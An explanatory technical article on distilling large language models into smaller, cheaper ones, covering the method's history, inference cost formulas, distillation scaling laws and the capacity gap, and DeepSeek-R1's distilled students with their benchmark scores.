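# Distillation of frontier AI models into smaller, cheaper ones

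## What distillation is and why smaller models cost less to run

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher is usually large and expensive to run, and the developer hopes to keep most of its ability in a smaller student that is much cheaper to run. The practice is common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a review of published training recipes, found it in recent models from Google, Nvidia and several of the large Chinese developers.

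### How a language model works and learns

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts; a "7B" model has about 7 billion of them. The model combines the tokens in a text with its parameters through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "the capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 95%, with the rest spread over thousands of others. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A thousand-token answer takes about a thousand runs, which is why people count running costs per token.

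Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective but uses a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, so that the model learns to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example answers. A procedure scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones.

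DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clear example of RL. DeepSeek started with V3's pretrained base model, had it attempt each question 16 times, and rewarded attempts that reached the correct final answer in the required format. It did not constrain the text the model wrote before its final answer, which is called the reasoning trace. As training went on, the traces grew longer and included more checking and backtracking. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base, alternating rounds of fine-tuning and RL. It released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

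Reinforcement learning gets little information from each attempt. An R1-Zero attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 late in training, and received a single score at the end. A teacher model can supply a target for each token, and Hugging Face found that developers repeatedly gave this as a reason for using distillation.

### Three forms of distillation

In soft-label distillation, the student trains to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token. Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, illustrates the principle with a hypothetical teacher that gives an image an 85% chance of showing a motorcycle, 12% an e-bike and 2.7% a donkey. The student can learn from these probabilities that the image resembles an e-bike, which the label "motorcycle" alone would leave out.

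In trace distillation, the teacher writes out answers, including its step-by-step reasoning, and the student learns from that text through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts and the teacher scores every token. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the motive for the on-policy method is that a student that has seen only the teacher's solutions gets no guidance on how to continue after its own wrong step.

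The form of distillation a developer can use depends on what they can get from the teacher. Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* of a course on training methods that token-by-token matching also requires both models to split text into tokens the same way, which mostly limits it to models from the same company's family. Trace distillation needs only the teacher's text, so it works between almost any two models, including a competitor's. When people complain that Chinese models "distill from" GPT or Claude, they mean training on those models' outputs, which Lambert distinguishes from the older technical sense of matching a full distribution. Closed services have stopped returning full reasoning traces, which has pushed developers towards open-weight teachers, whose traces anyone can collect.

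### From model compression to language models

Distillation is older than today's language models. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil wanted the accuracy of an ensemble, a group of models that vote on each answer, without the expense of running every model. They ran unlabelled examples through the ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained one small neural network to reproduce them. According to Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

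Ba and Caruana tested distillation on the recognition of speech sounds in 2014. A shallow network with about 12 million parameters made errors on 23.1% of sounds after ordinary training. A network of about the same size, trained to imitate an ensemble of nine deeper networks, made errors on 21.6%. So the small network could hold a better solution than ordinary training found. A solution may take a large model to discover but fit in a much smaller one, which is probably the best general reason to expect distillation to work. But the ensemble's own error rate was 18.5%, so imitation closed only about a third of the gap. Ba and Caruana attributed the shortfall to a lack of unlabelled data.

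Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name a year later in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a large network, the teacher, to read handwritten digits. They then trained a smaller one, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities, which they first flattened so that small probabilities would count for more. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. The student made 146 when it learned from the labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. With one correction, which they tuned on the test set, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in that set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

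Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended distillation to models that write text, in their case translations. They compared training the student to match the teacher's probabilities word by word with training it on translations the teacher had written. On English to German, the teacher's translations worked better. This is somewhat surprising, because the teacher's single best translation held only 1 to 2% of its total probability, and the student never saw the rest. Their best student ran 10 times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Only part of that speedup came from its smaller size. The teacher tracked several candidate translations at each step, while the student, after this training, did about as well by always choosing the most likely next word. Trace distillation also trains the student on text the teacher has written, but the texts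 are longer.

### What sets the cost of a token

Running costs matter because they recur. Erdil (2025) notes in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that the total computation used to run models has grown to roughly equal, and in some cases exceed, the computation used to train them.

Two things take up a chip's time when it produces a token. One is arithmetic. Each parameter in use contributes one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 operations per parameter. The other is reading the parameters out of memory, which the chip has to do afresh for each new token. Providers spread the cost of that reading by batching: they serve many users at once, and one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. For a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) and short texts, Erdil combines these into one formula:

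$$\text{chip-seconds per token} = \max\left(\frac{p\,N}{b\,B},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per parameter, $b$ the number of users in the batch, $B$ the bytes the chip can read per second, and $C$ the operations it can perform per second. The formula takes the larger of the two terms because a chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity determines the speed. A bigger batch shrinks the reading term but not the arithmetic term, so adding users no longer makes a token cheaper once arithmetic is the slower of the two.

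Both terms are proportional to $N$, so a dense model of half the size should cost half as much per token. Market prices in 2024 followed this only loosely. Erdil cites one provider that charged 20 cents per million tokens for the 8B version of Meta's Llama 3 and 90 cents for the 70B version, so the larger model cost 4.5 times as much but was almost 9 times the size. The smaller model was also faster, at about 400 tokens per second compared with 150.

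Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how much batching can achieve by modeling the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The model has about a trillion parameters, which fill 500 GB at half a byte each, and the rack needs roughly 0.9 milliseconds to read them. Each read produces one token per user, so a batch of 800 users gets 800 tokens from a single read. The gains run out at about 870 users per rack if each request has 8,000 tokens of input, and at about 130 users if it has 25,000. Long inputs add work that the formula above leaves out, because the model must relate each new token to all the earlier ones. The rack also has to store and reread a separate record of each user's text (the KV cache), and batching cannot share that work among users.

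Many large models, including Kimi K2.6 and R1, are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The amount of arithmetic for each token depends only on the parameters it uses, called the active parameters. But the chips must hold every expert in memory, because any token might need it. When serving many users at once, the chips also read most of the experts, because different users' tokens go to different ones. If each token uses one expert in 16, chosen at random, then by Erdil's formula the chips read a sixteenth of the experts for a single user's token, 64% for a batch of 16 users, and 98% for a batch of 64.

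### DeepSeek-R1 and its students by size

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek distilled it into six dense students with nominal sizes from 1.5B to 70B. The table covers R1 and four of the students. Its compute figures use the rule of 2 operations per active parameter, and its memory figures are based on an assumed one byte per weight.

| Model | Active parameters | Operations per token | Memory for the weights |
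|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 74 billion | 671 GB |
| 70B student | 70 billion | 140 billion | 70 GB |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 64 billion | 32 GB |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 14 billion | 7 GB |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 GB |

The 32B student has a twenty-first of R1's weights but does almost as much arithmetic per token, so it mostly saves memory. Its weights fit on a single 80 GB chip such as Nvidia's H100, while R1's need at least nine, not counting the memory needed for users' text. The 70B student needs nearly twice as many operations per token as R1. Arithmetic and memory both fall substantially only with the smaller students. The 7B model needs about a fifth of R1's arithmetic and a hundredth of its memory, and the 1.5B model would fit on a phone.

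How much money the 32B student's smaller memory use saves depends on traffic. With a single user, R1 reads only its active parameters, about 37 GB per token against the student's 32 GB. With a few hundred users, R1's chips read nearly all 671 GB at each step while the student's still read 32 GB, so the student is up to 21 times cheaper. With thousands of users in a batch, each token's share of the reading becomes small, arithmetic accounts for most of the cost, and the two models cost nearly the same again. By Erdil's formulas, R1 needs a batch about 18 times as large as a dense model's (671 divided by 37) to reach that point. A company with heavy traffic may be able to fill such batches and would then save little per token with the 32B student, but a university or small firm running its own copy could not fill them and would save a lot.

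These figures are rough. They leave out the KV cache and communication between chips, and real systems run well below the hardware's rated speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to measured runs, chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The figures are also costs per token, so a student that writes longer answers than its teacher, or fails more often and has to retry, loses part of the saving.

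### Tests and scores

Three tests come up repeatedly in the evidence on what students learn:

- AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number.
- GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a PhD student.
- SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a real code repository and a description of a bug or a missing feature, and runs tests to check whether the model's changes work. It is a harder relative of SWE-Bench Verified, the version that DeepSeek used for R1.

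The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. A single run is noisy, particularly on AIME, where one year's two papers have only 30 problems between them and each is worth more than 3 percentage points. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper therefore samples $k$ attempts per problem and averages them:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. For AIME and GPQA-Diamond, $k$ was 64. A different measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. The two can lie far apart. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 10%, but if its attempts are independent its pass@10 is about 65%. Training can therefore raise pass@1 a great deal by making a model more reliable on problems that it could already solve now and then, and leave pass@k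 at large $k$ almost where it was.

Test questions can also leak into training data. DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution. But *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this filter misses paraphrases, so scores on tests published before 2024 may be somewhat too high.

### Two open questions

The table shows the saving per token but not the quality of the output. Early experiments do not settle how much of a teacher's ability a student of a given size keeps, or which abilities it loses, even for simple tasks. Hinton's digit reader kept nearly all of its teacher's accuracy, while Ba and Caruana's speech network closed a third of the gap.

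The other question is whether distillation can do more than compress larger models. Some of its newer uses involve no larger teacher. Hugging Face describes two examples. For its V4 model, DeepSeek used RL to train a separate specialist for each domain, then distilled all of them into a single model. The software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 to match what the same model produces when its prompt contains a helpful hint. If students can become better than all their teachers, distillation can advance the frontier of AI. It might also do so indirectly, if cheaper serving frees computing power for research. Otherwise it only makes existing abilities cheaper, which would still matter a good deal to the people who pay for them.

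## Scaling laws: how closely a student can follow its teacher

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Developers use these laws to plan large runs from the results of small ones. Researchers have also fitted scaling laws to distillation, so for small models, developers can estimate how closely a student will match its teacher and whether distillation is worth the computation.

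### The loss a student minimizes

In ordinary pretraining, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its average over a text is the cross-entropy, and lower is better. Soft-label distillation replaces the one correct token with the teacher's whole distribution:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau^2 \sum_a p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}}$$

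The sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. Each model calculates its probabilities, $p_T$ for the teacher and $p_S$ for the student, from its raw scores $z$. $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the text so far is "she poured herself a bowl of", and the next word in the training text is "soup". Here is how two students could do at a temperature of 1.

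| | "soup" | "cereal" | "tea" | Loss on the word "soup" | Loss on the teacher's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 35% | 5% | | |
| Student A | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Student B | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.51 | 1.41 |

The ordinary loss is the same for both students, although student B has "cereal" and "tea" the wrong way round, but the soft-label loss is higher for student B. (Student A's 0.82 is the lowest possible value. It is not zero because the teacher is itself uncertain.) Ordinary training would eventually correct student B, since "cereal" does follow in many similar texts, but only after processing many of them. The teacher gives the proportions on the first example. Soft labels should therefore help most when data or computing power is short, and matter less as both grow.

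Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. At $\tau = 2$ the teacher's 60, 35 and 5% become 49, 37 and 14%. This also shrinks the training signal by a factor of $\tau^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiplied the distillation loss by $\tau^2$ to keep its weight relative to the ordinary loss about the same. A high temperature helped their digit classifier, but it does not seem to help language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and got the best students at 1. They suggest that language is already ambiguous enough, because many words can follow most sentences, and that the student needs the teacher's original probabilities.

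### Apple's distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran what they believed was the largest controlled study of distillation up to then. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text from a public collection called C4. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on text that the teacher had not trained on. In one set of experiments the researchers held the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data, in another they held the student fixed and varied the teacher, and in a third they varied both. They fitted this law to 697 runs:

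$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\cdot M\cdot R$$

$$R = \left(A\,N_S^{-\alpha}+B\,D_S^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad M = \left[1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right]^{-c_1 f_1}$$

$L_S$ is the student's cross-entropy on real text and $L_T$ is the teacher's. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap, which is the product of three factors.

- The last factor, $R$, depends on the student's parameters $N_S$ and the tokens $D_S$ it trains on. It falls as either grows, with diminishing returns.
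- The first factor, $1/L_T^{c_0}$, grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.
- The middle factor, $M$, compares the teacher with $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. It is close to 1 when the teacher is much better than that, and close to 0 when the teacher is much worse. In the second case the student copies its teacher almost perfectly and ends up about as bad.

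The remaining letters are constants estimated from the data. The law's predictions fell within about 1% of the measured losses, including for models stronger than those used in the fit.

The formula does not include the teacher's size or training data. These matter only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should produce the same student if their losses are equal. In that case, the small teacher has the advantage of being cheaper to run.

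### The capacity gap

The law also describes the capacity gap, the finding that beyond some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student. The table shows what the published constants imply for a student of 198 million parameters distilled on 128 billion tokens. It assumes each teacher was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computation.

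| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | | 2.48 |
| 400M | 2.59 | 2.60 |
| 900M | 2.40 | 2.48 |
| 2.4B | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| 7.75B | 2.00 | 2.47 |

The best teacher in the table is about 12 times the student's size. The larger 7.75B teacher loses about half of the improvement over ordinary training. But a teacher that is too weak does far more harm than one that is too strong. Even the best teacher improves the loss by only 0.03, so the student assigns the correct token about 3% more probability on average.

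Busbridge and colleagues proved in a simplified setting that a better teacher can produce a worse student. In this setting, a model is a weighted sum of basic patterns, and the total size of the weights is limited. Suppose that the truth consists of 100 patterns, each with a weight of 1, and that the squares of a model's weights may add up to at most 25. A teacher that can represent only the first 25 patterns can give each its correct weight of 1. A teacher that can represent all 100 has to lower each weight to 0.5 to stay within the limit. The second teacher is still more accurate overall, with an error (the square root of the summed squared differences from the truth) of 5.0, compared with 8.7 for the first. A student that can represent only the first 25 patterns learns weights of 1 from the weaker teacher and ends with an error of 8.7. From the stronger teacher it learns weights of 0.5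 and ends with an error of 9.0. The student does worse because the stronger teacher's weights are less accurate on the first 25 patterns, and the student can't represent the other 75.

They then reproduced the effect in small neural networks on an artificial task that mixed easy cases, where the answer could be read directly, with hard ones that needed a lookup. As the teacher grew, a mid-sized student first improved and then got worse. The same happened when they kept the teacher's size fixed and trained it on more data, so the cause is how much the teacher has learned, and making it larger is only one way to increase that. In the language experiments, too, the distance between the teacher's and the student's distributions grew with every improvement in the teacher.

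Theoretical work on simple classifiers points to a similar limit. According to *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), a low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that the training data bring out and the student can represent. If so, choosing easier examples might help a small student as much as choosing a weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work: stopping the teacher's training early and distilling in steps through models of intermediate size.

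The capacity gap probably shouldn't much worry someone choosing a teacher, at least for trace distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) first repeated an earlier experiment that had found a capacity gap on mathematics problems, and found that most of the students were worse after distillation than before it. The earlier experiment had therefore mostly compared how much distillation from each teacher harmed the students. It had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the extra examples that the stronger teacher could provide.

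Kajitsuka and colleagues then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers far outscored students, and let a 14B and a 72B teacher each contribute every solution they got right. Distillation reliably helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those there were signs of a capacity gap, with the smallest students doing better under the weaker teacher. But where the two teachers' own scores were far apart, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. These were mostly single runs on small test sets, so the count of eight is shaky. The advice to prefer a clearly stronger teacher fits the table above, where overshooting costs little. (Long reasoning traces give very small students a separate problem, which later experiments examine directly.)

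### Who pays for the teacher

Whether distillation saves computation depends on which costs the developer has to count. Training a model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running it, or 6 operations per parameter instead of 2. With $N_T$ and $D_T$ for the teacher's parameters and training tokens, the full bill is approximately

$$C = \underbrace{6N_SD_S}_{\text{training the student}} + \underbrace{2N_TD_S}_{\text{teacher scores the text}} + \underbrace{6N_TD_T}_{\text{training the teacher}}$$

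The scoring term is included because the teacher must process every token the student learns from. Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training of the same student in four scenarios, with equal total computation for both methods.

| Charged to the student | Typical situation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither scoring nor teacher training | The teacher exists and its outputs are on disk | Distillation, up to a threshold |
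| Scoring only | The teacher exists, perhaps as a product | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Teacher training only | A new teacher whose stored outputs will serve many students | Ordinary training |
| Both | A new teacher for a single student | Ordinary training |

Training a 3B student on 1 trillion tokens takes $6 \times 3\times10^{9} \times 10^{12} = 1.8\times10^{22}$ operations. Scoring those tokens with a 30B teacher adds $2 \times 30\times10^{9} \times 10^{12} = 6\times10^{22}$, more than three times as many as training the student. If the developer also has to train the teacher, on 600 billion tokens, that adds another $1.1\times10^{23}$, and the total is about ten times the computation needed to train the student alone. If ten such students share the teacher's stored outputs, each one's share of the teacher's computation falls to about $1.7\times10^{22}$ operations, slightly less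 than its own training.

Apple's laws predict a loss of 1.83 for this teacher. For a student trained on 100 billion tokens, they predict a loss of 2.07 with distillation and 2.12 with ordinary training. At 1 trillion tokens, the predictions are 1.99 and 2.00, so distillation's advantage almost disappears. A developer who instead used the teacher's scoring computation for more ordinary training could process 4.3 trillion tokens and reach a loss of about 1.96. These figures are extrapolated beyond the models Apple trained, and the final differences are not much larger than the laws' error. But they illustrate a pattern that Busbridge and colleagues found throughout, which is that ordinary training matches or beats distillation when given enough data or computation.

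Ordinary training eventually catches up with distillation because distillation doesn't change what a model of a given size can represent. Using a teacher only speeds up training. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the best model of that size, while distillation produces a worse one unless the teacher is exactly right for the student. Larger students need more training before ordinary training catches up, because they take longer to reach their limit, so distillation is more attractive for a 10B student than for a 500M one at the same large budget.

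Busbridge and colleagues report that a 500M student needs about three quarters of the usual computation to reach a loss of 2.4, and a 10B student needs about half to reach 2.2. They attach these figures to the scenario that counts the computation for both training and running the teacher, which contradicts their conclusion about that scenario. The figures most likely belong to a case where the teacher already exists.

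The best teacher also depends on where most of the compute goes. If most of it goes to scoring tokens for the student, a small teacher trained for as long as possible is best, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If most of it goes to training the teacher, and the teacher's outputs will be reused, the usual 20 training tokens per parameter is best. When both count and the compute budget is large, the optimal teacher is only slightly bigger than the student.

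Reusing a teacher's outputs is difficult because they take up so much storage. A full distribution over Apple's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens takes 129 KB per token of text, or 260 petabytes for the whole of C4. Keeping only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, which is more than distillation usually lowers it. Giving the ordinary loss a 30% weight in training reduced this increase to 0.01 or less, so a developer can store a small part of the teacher's output with very little effect on the student's performance.

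By this accounting, distillation suits a large AI company that already runs a big model for its customers, because it has already paid for the teacher and can distill it into a family of smaller models. A company that wants only one small model and has no access to a teacher is better off training that model directly.

### What cross-entropy leaves out

These results concern cross-entropy on English web text, which people care about mainly because it tends to track more useful abilities. In Apple's experiments, it tracked scores on simple tests of common sense and reading. But most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. C4 is poor material for learning to reason, and the models were small. So the law cannot show how much reasoning ability a student keeps. The study also did not include trace distillation.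 Busbridge and colleagues expected their broad findings to hold there but said they could not be sure.

Evidence also suggests that factors other than the teacher's loss matter when the student is tested on text unlike its training text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers of 0.7B to 8B parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens of educational web text and distilled each into a 1.7B student. On held-out text of the same kind, their results were much like Apple's. When training relied heavily on the teacher, the teacher's loss predicted the student's gain regardless of the teacher's size.

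On other kinds of text, and on 15 question-answering tests, a smaller teacher trained on more tokens often produced a better student than a larger teacher with a lower loss. Among the teachers trained longest, the 1.7B one improved the student's average test score by 4.3% over ordinary training, the 3.8B one by 3.5% and the 8B one by 2.8%. These are relative improvements on a score of about 40%, so the best and worst of the three are around half a percentage point apart, and I would not put much weight on the exact order. The more robust finding is that making the teacher nearly five times larger did not visibly improve the student's scores on these tests.

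*Distilled Pretraining* reports that models pretrained with distillation gained much more from extra computation when answering, but were worse at in-context learning (picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt). Two models with the same cross-entropy loss could therefore suit quite different uses.

### A law for on-policy distillation

Apple's law does not apply directly to on-policy distillation. Song and Zheng point out that it assumes a fixed body of text, whereas an on-policy student trains on its own attempts, which change as it learns. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate law for this case in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, using accuracy on mathematics problems instead of cross-entropy.

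They used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5B to 14B. They first trained each size with RL on 14,800 problems to make a teacher. Then they paired every teacher with a student of every size that had not had the RL, which gave 25 combinations, and recorded the best score each student reached on 6,300 other problems. Their law predicts the share of problems the student still gets wrong:

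$$1-G_S = 0.97\; N_S^{-0.30}\; N_T^{\,0.27}\; (1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

$G_S$ and $G_T$ are the student's and the teacher's scores, and the sizes are in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the student's size in place of the teacher's, along with the score of a teacher of that size. Halving the teacher's errors nearly halves the student's. If the teacher is no larger than the original student, doubling the student's size removes about a fifth of the student's errors.

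To test the law, Bao and colleagues left out the largest student or the largest teacher, refitted the constants, and predicted the missing results. The typical error was 0.6 points when they left out the student and 0.7 when they left out the teacher. When they left out each size in turn, the error rose to 1.7 points, but a version of the law that used only the models' sizes had twice that error.

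The term $N_T^{\,0.27}$ surprisingly implies that if two teachers have the same score, the smaller one produces the better student. Bao and colleagues checked this with a 7B student. A 1.5B teacher that scored 63.6% brought the student to 77.5%, while a 3B teacher that scored 66.0% brought it only to 73.8%. The law had predicted 74.1% for the 3B teacher without having been fitted to this case.

The difference may have come from the teachers' RL rather than their size, though. To get a 3B teacher with such a low score, the researchers had to take it from a tenth of the way through its RL, while the 1.5B teacher had finished. The 3B model owed more of its score to its size, an advantage a 7B student already has. A student may learn mainly what RL added to its teacher, and the score alone doesn't show how much that was. Another result fits this explanation. When the researchers distilled the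 0.5B teacher into a 1.5B model, the student scored 53.0% against its teacher's 39.8%. (The student beat its teacher in every pair where it was the larger model, which bears on whether distillation can do more than compress.) Yet a 3B student scored slightly lower when taught by this distilled 1.5B model than by the 0.5B teacher, 60.4% against 61.4%. The 1.5B model was larger and scored higher, but everything it had learned from RL had come from the 0.5B model.

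The estimate also rests on few runs. Among the original 25 pairs, the teachers' sizes and scores rose together almost perfectly, so no analysis could separate the effects of size and score. Bao and colleagues separated them by adding five runs with teachers that had themselves been trained by distillation. All the evidence comes from one model family and one subject, and mostly from single runs.

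For compressing large models, the law's more serious limitation is its assumption that a teacher's size makes no difference once it exceeds the student's. This was too optimistic for the smallest students. The 0.5B student reached 40.8% with the 3B teacher, 39.0% with the 7B and 37.7% with the 14B. RL applied directly to the 0.5B model gave 39.8%, so in this experiment even the best of the larger teachers improved on training without a teacher by only about one point.

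## Experiments with reasoning traces: DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

Scaling laws estimate how well a student will predict text, but not how much of its teacher's reasoning ability it will learn. The best-known evidence on this comes from six students that DeepSeek made by trace distillation and released with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek published the recipe and the scores, along with a comparison model trained by RL instead.

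### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek started with problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Its teacher model wrote several solutions to each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Software could check most of them by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code. For the rest, DeepSeek showed its V3 model the reference answer and had it judge the solution. DeepSeek also threw out solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 samples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, some of them reused from V3's fine-tuning data.

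The finished set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Mathematics made up 49% of the samples and code 26%. Science and logic together made up less than 3%.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models on this text, going through it two or three times. Four were Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters, and two were Llama models from Meta, with 8B and 70B. Alibaba had already specialized the two smallest Qwen models in mathematics.

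According to the detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*, the reasoning traces came from an earlier version of R1 that had completed only the first main round of RL. DeepSeek made the final R1 by fine-tuning V3's base model on the same 800,000 samples as the students, then giving it a second round of RL. The students had no RL after fine-tuning because DeepSeek wanted to show what distillation could do alone, though it said that RL would probably improve them a lot. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025) soon supported this for the smallest student, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 28.9% to 39.3% with RL.

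The traces were cheap to create. DeepSeek estimated that its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours to create, or $10,000 at $2 per hour. The RL and fine-tuning that produced R1-Zero and R1 cost another $284,000, not including V3's pretraining. The scaling laws favor distillation when the developer has already paid for the teacher, as DeepSeek had.

### How much of R1's score the students kept

The table gives pass@1 scores in percent, with each student's share of R1's score in brackets. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

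| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 (88%) | 94.5 (97%) | 65.2 (91%) | 57.5 (87%) |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 (91%) | 94.3 (97%) | 62.1 (87%) | 57.2 (87%) |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 (87%) | 93.9 (97%) | 59.1 (83%) | 53.1 (81%) |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 (63%) | 89.1 (92%) | 49.0 (69%) | 39.6 (60%) |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 (70%) | 92.8 (95%) | 49.1 (69%) | 37.6 (57%) |
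| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 (36%) | 83.9 (86%) | 33.8 (47%) | 16.9 (26%) |

Students of 14B and up kept more than 80% of R1's score on every test, and the losses grew quickly below that size. The percentages also depend heavily on the test. The 1.5B student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but 26% on LiveCodeBench. It kept 47% of R1's score on GPQA-Diamond, but this overstates its ability because guessing among the four options scores 25%. If we count only points above guessing, it kept 19%.

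Reporting the student's score as a share of the teacher's also credits distillation with abilities the student already had. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, measured the Qwen2.5-32B base model at 16.8% on AIME 2024 and 34.9% on GPQA-Diamond. Their test settings differed a little from DeepSeek's, but by these figures distillation closed 89% of the gap between the base model and R1 on AIME and 74% on GPQA-Diamond. One explanation for the difference is that science questions depend more on stored facts and were rare in the training data. The 70B student did better than the 32B on GPQA-Diamond and slightly worse on AIME, which fits this explanation, although the two students also come from different model families.

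The 1.5B student attracted attention because it beat GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%. On GPQA-Diamond it was far behind, 33.8% to 49.9%. Distillation had made it good at competition math for its size, but not a general substitute for a large model.

DeepSeek also let each model attempt every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised the 7B student's score from 55.5% to 83.3%, and R1's from 79.8% to 86.7%. So on most of the problems that the 7B student often got wrong, its most common answer was still correct, and it mainly lacked reliability. However, if the answers are equally long, 64 attempts by the 7B student take about 12 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by R1.

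### The same base model trained by RL

The students' scores do not rule out that the same models could have learned to reason through RL without a teacher, as R1-Zero did. To test this, DeepSeek trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model by RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
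|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL model on every test. On one of them, it led by 25.6 points in single attempts (pass@1) and by 23.3 points with majority voting. Some summaries understate this lead by comparing the distilled model's pass@1 score of 72.6 with the RL model's majority-vote score of 60.0.

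The RL run was large, with 512 attempts per step and more than 5 million in total. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the model generated and trained on about 26 billion tokens, while the distilled model trained on 9 to 13 billion. Distillation therefore probably also used less computation, excluding what was used to train R1.

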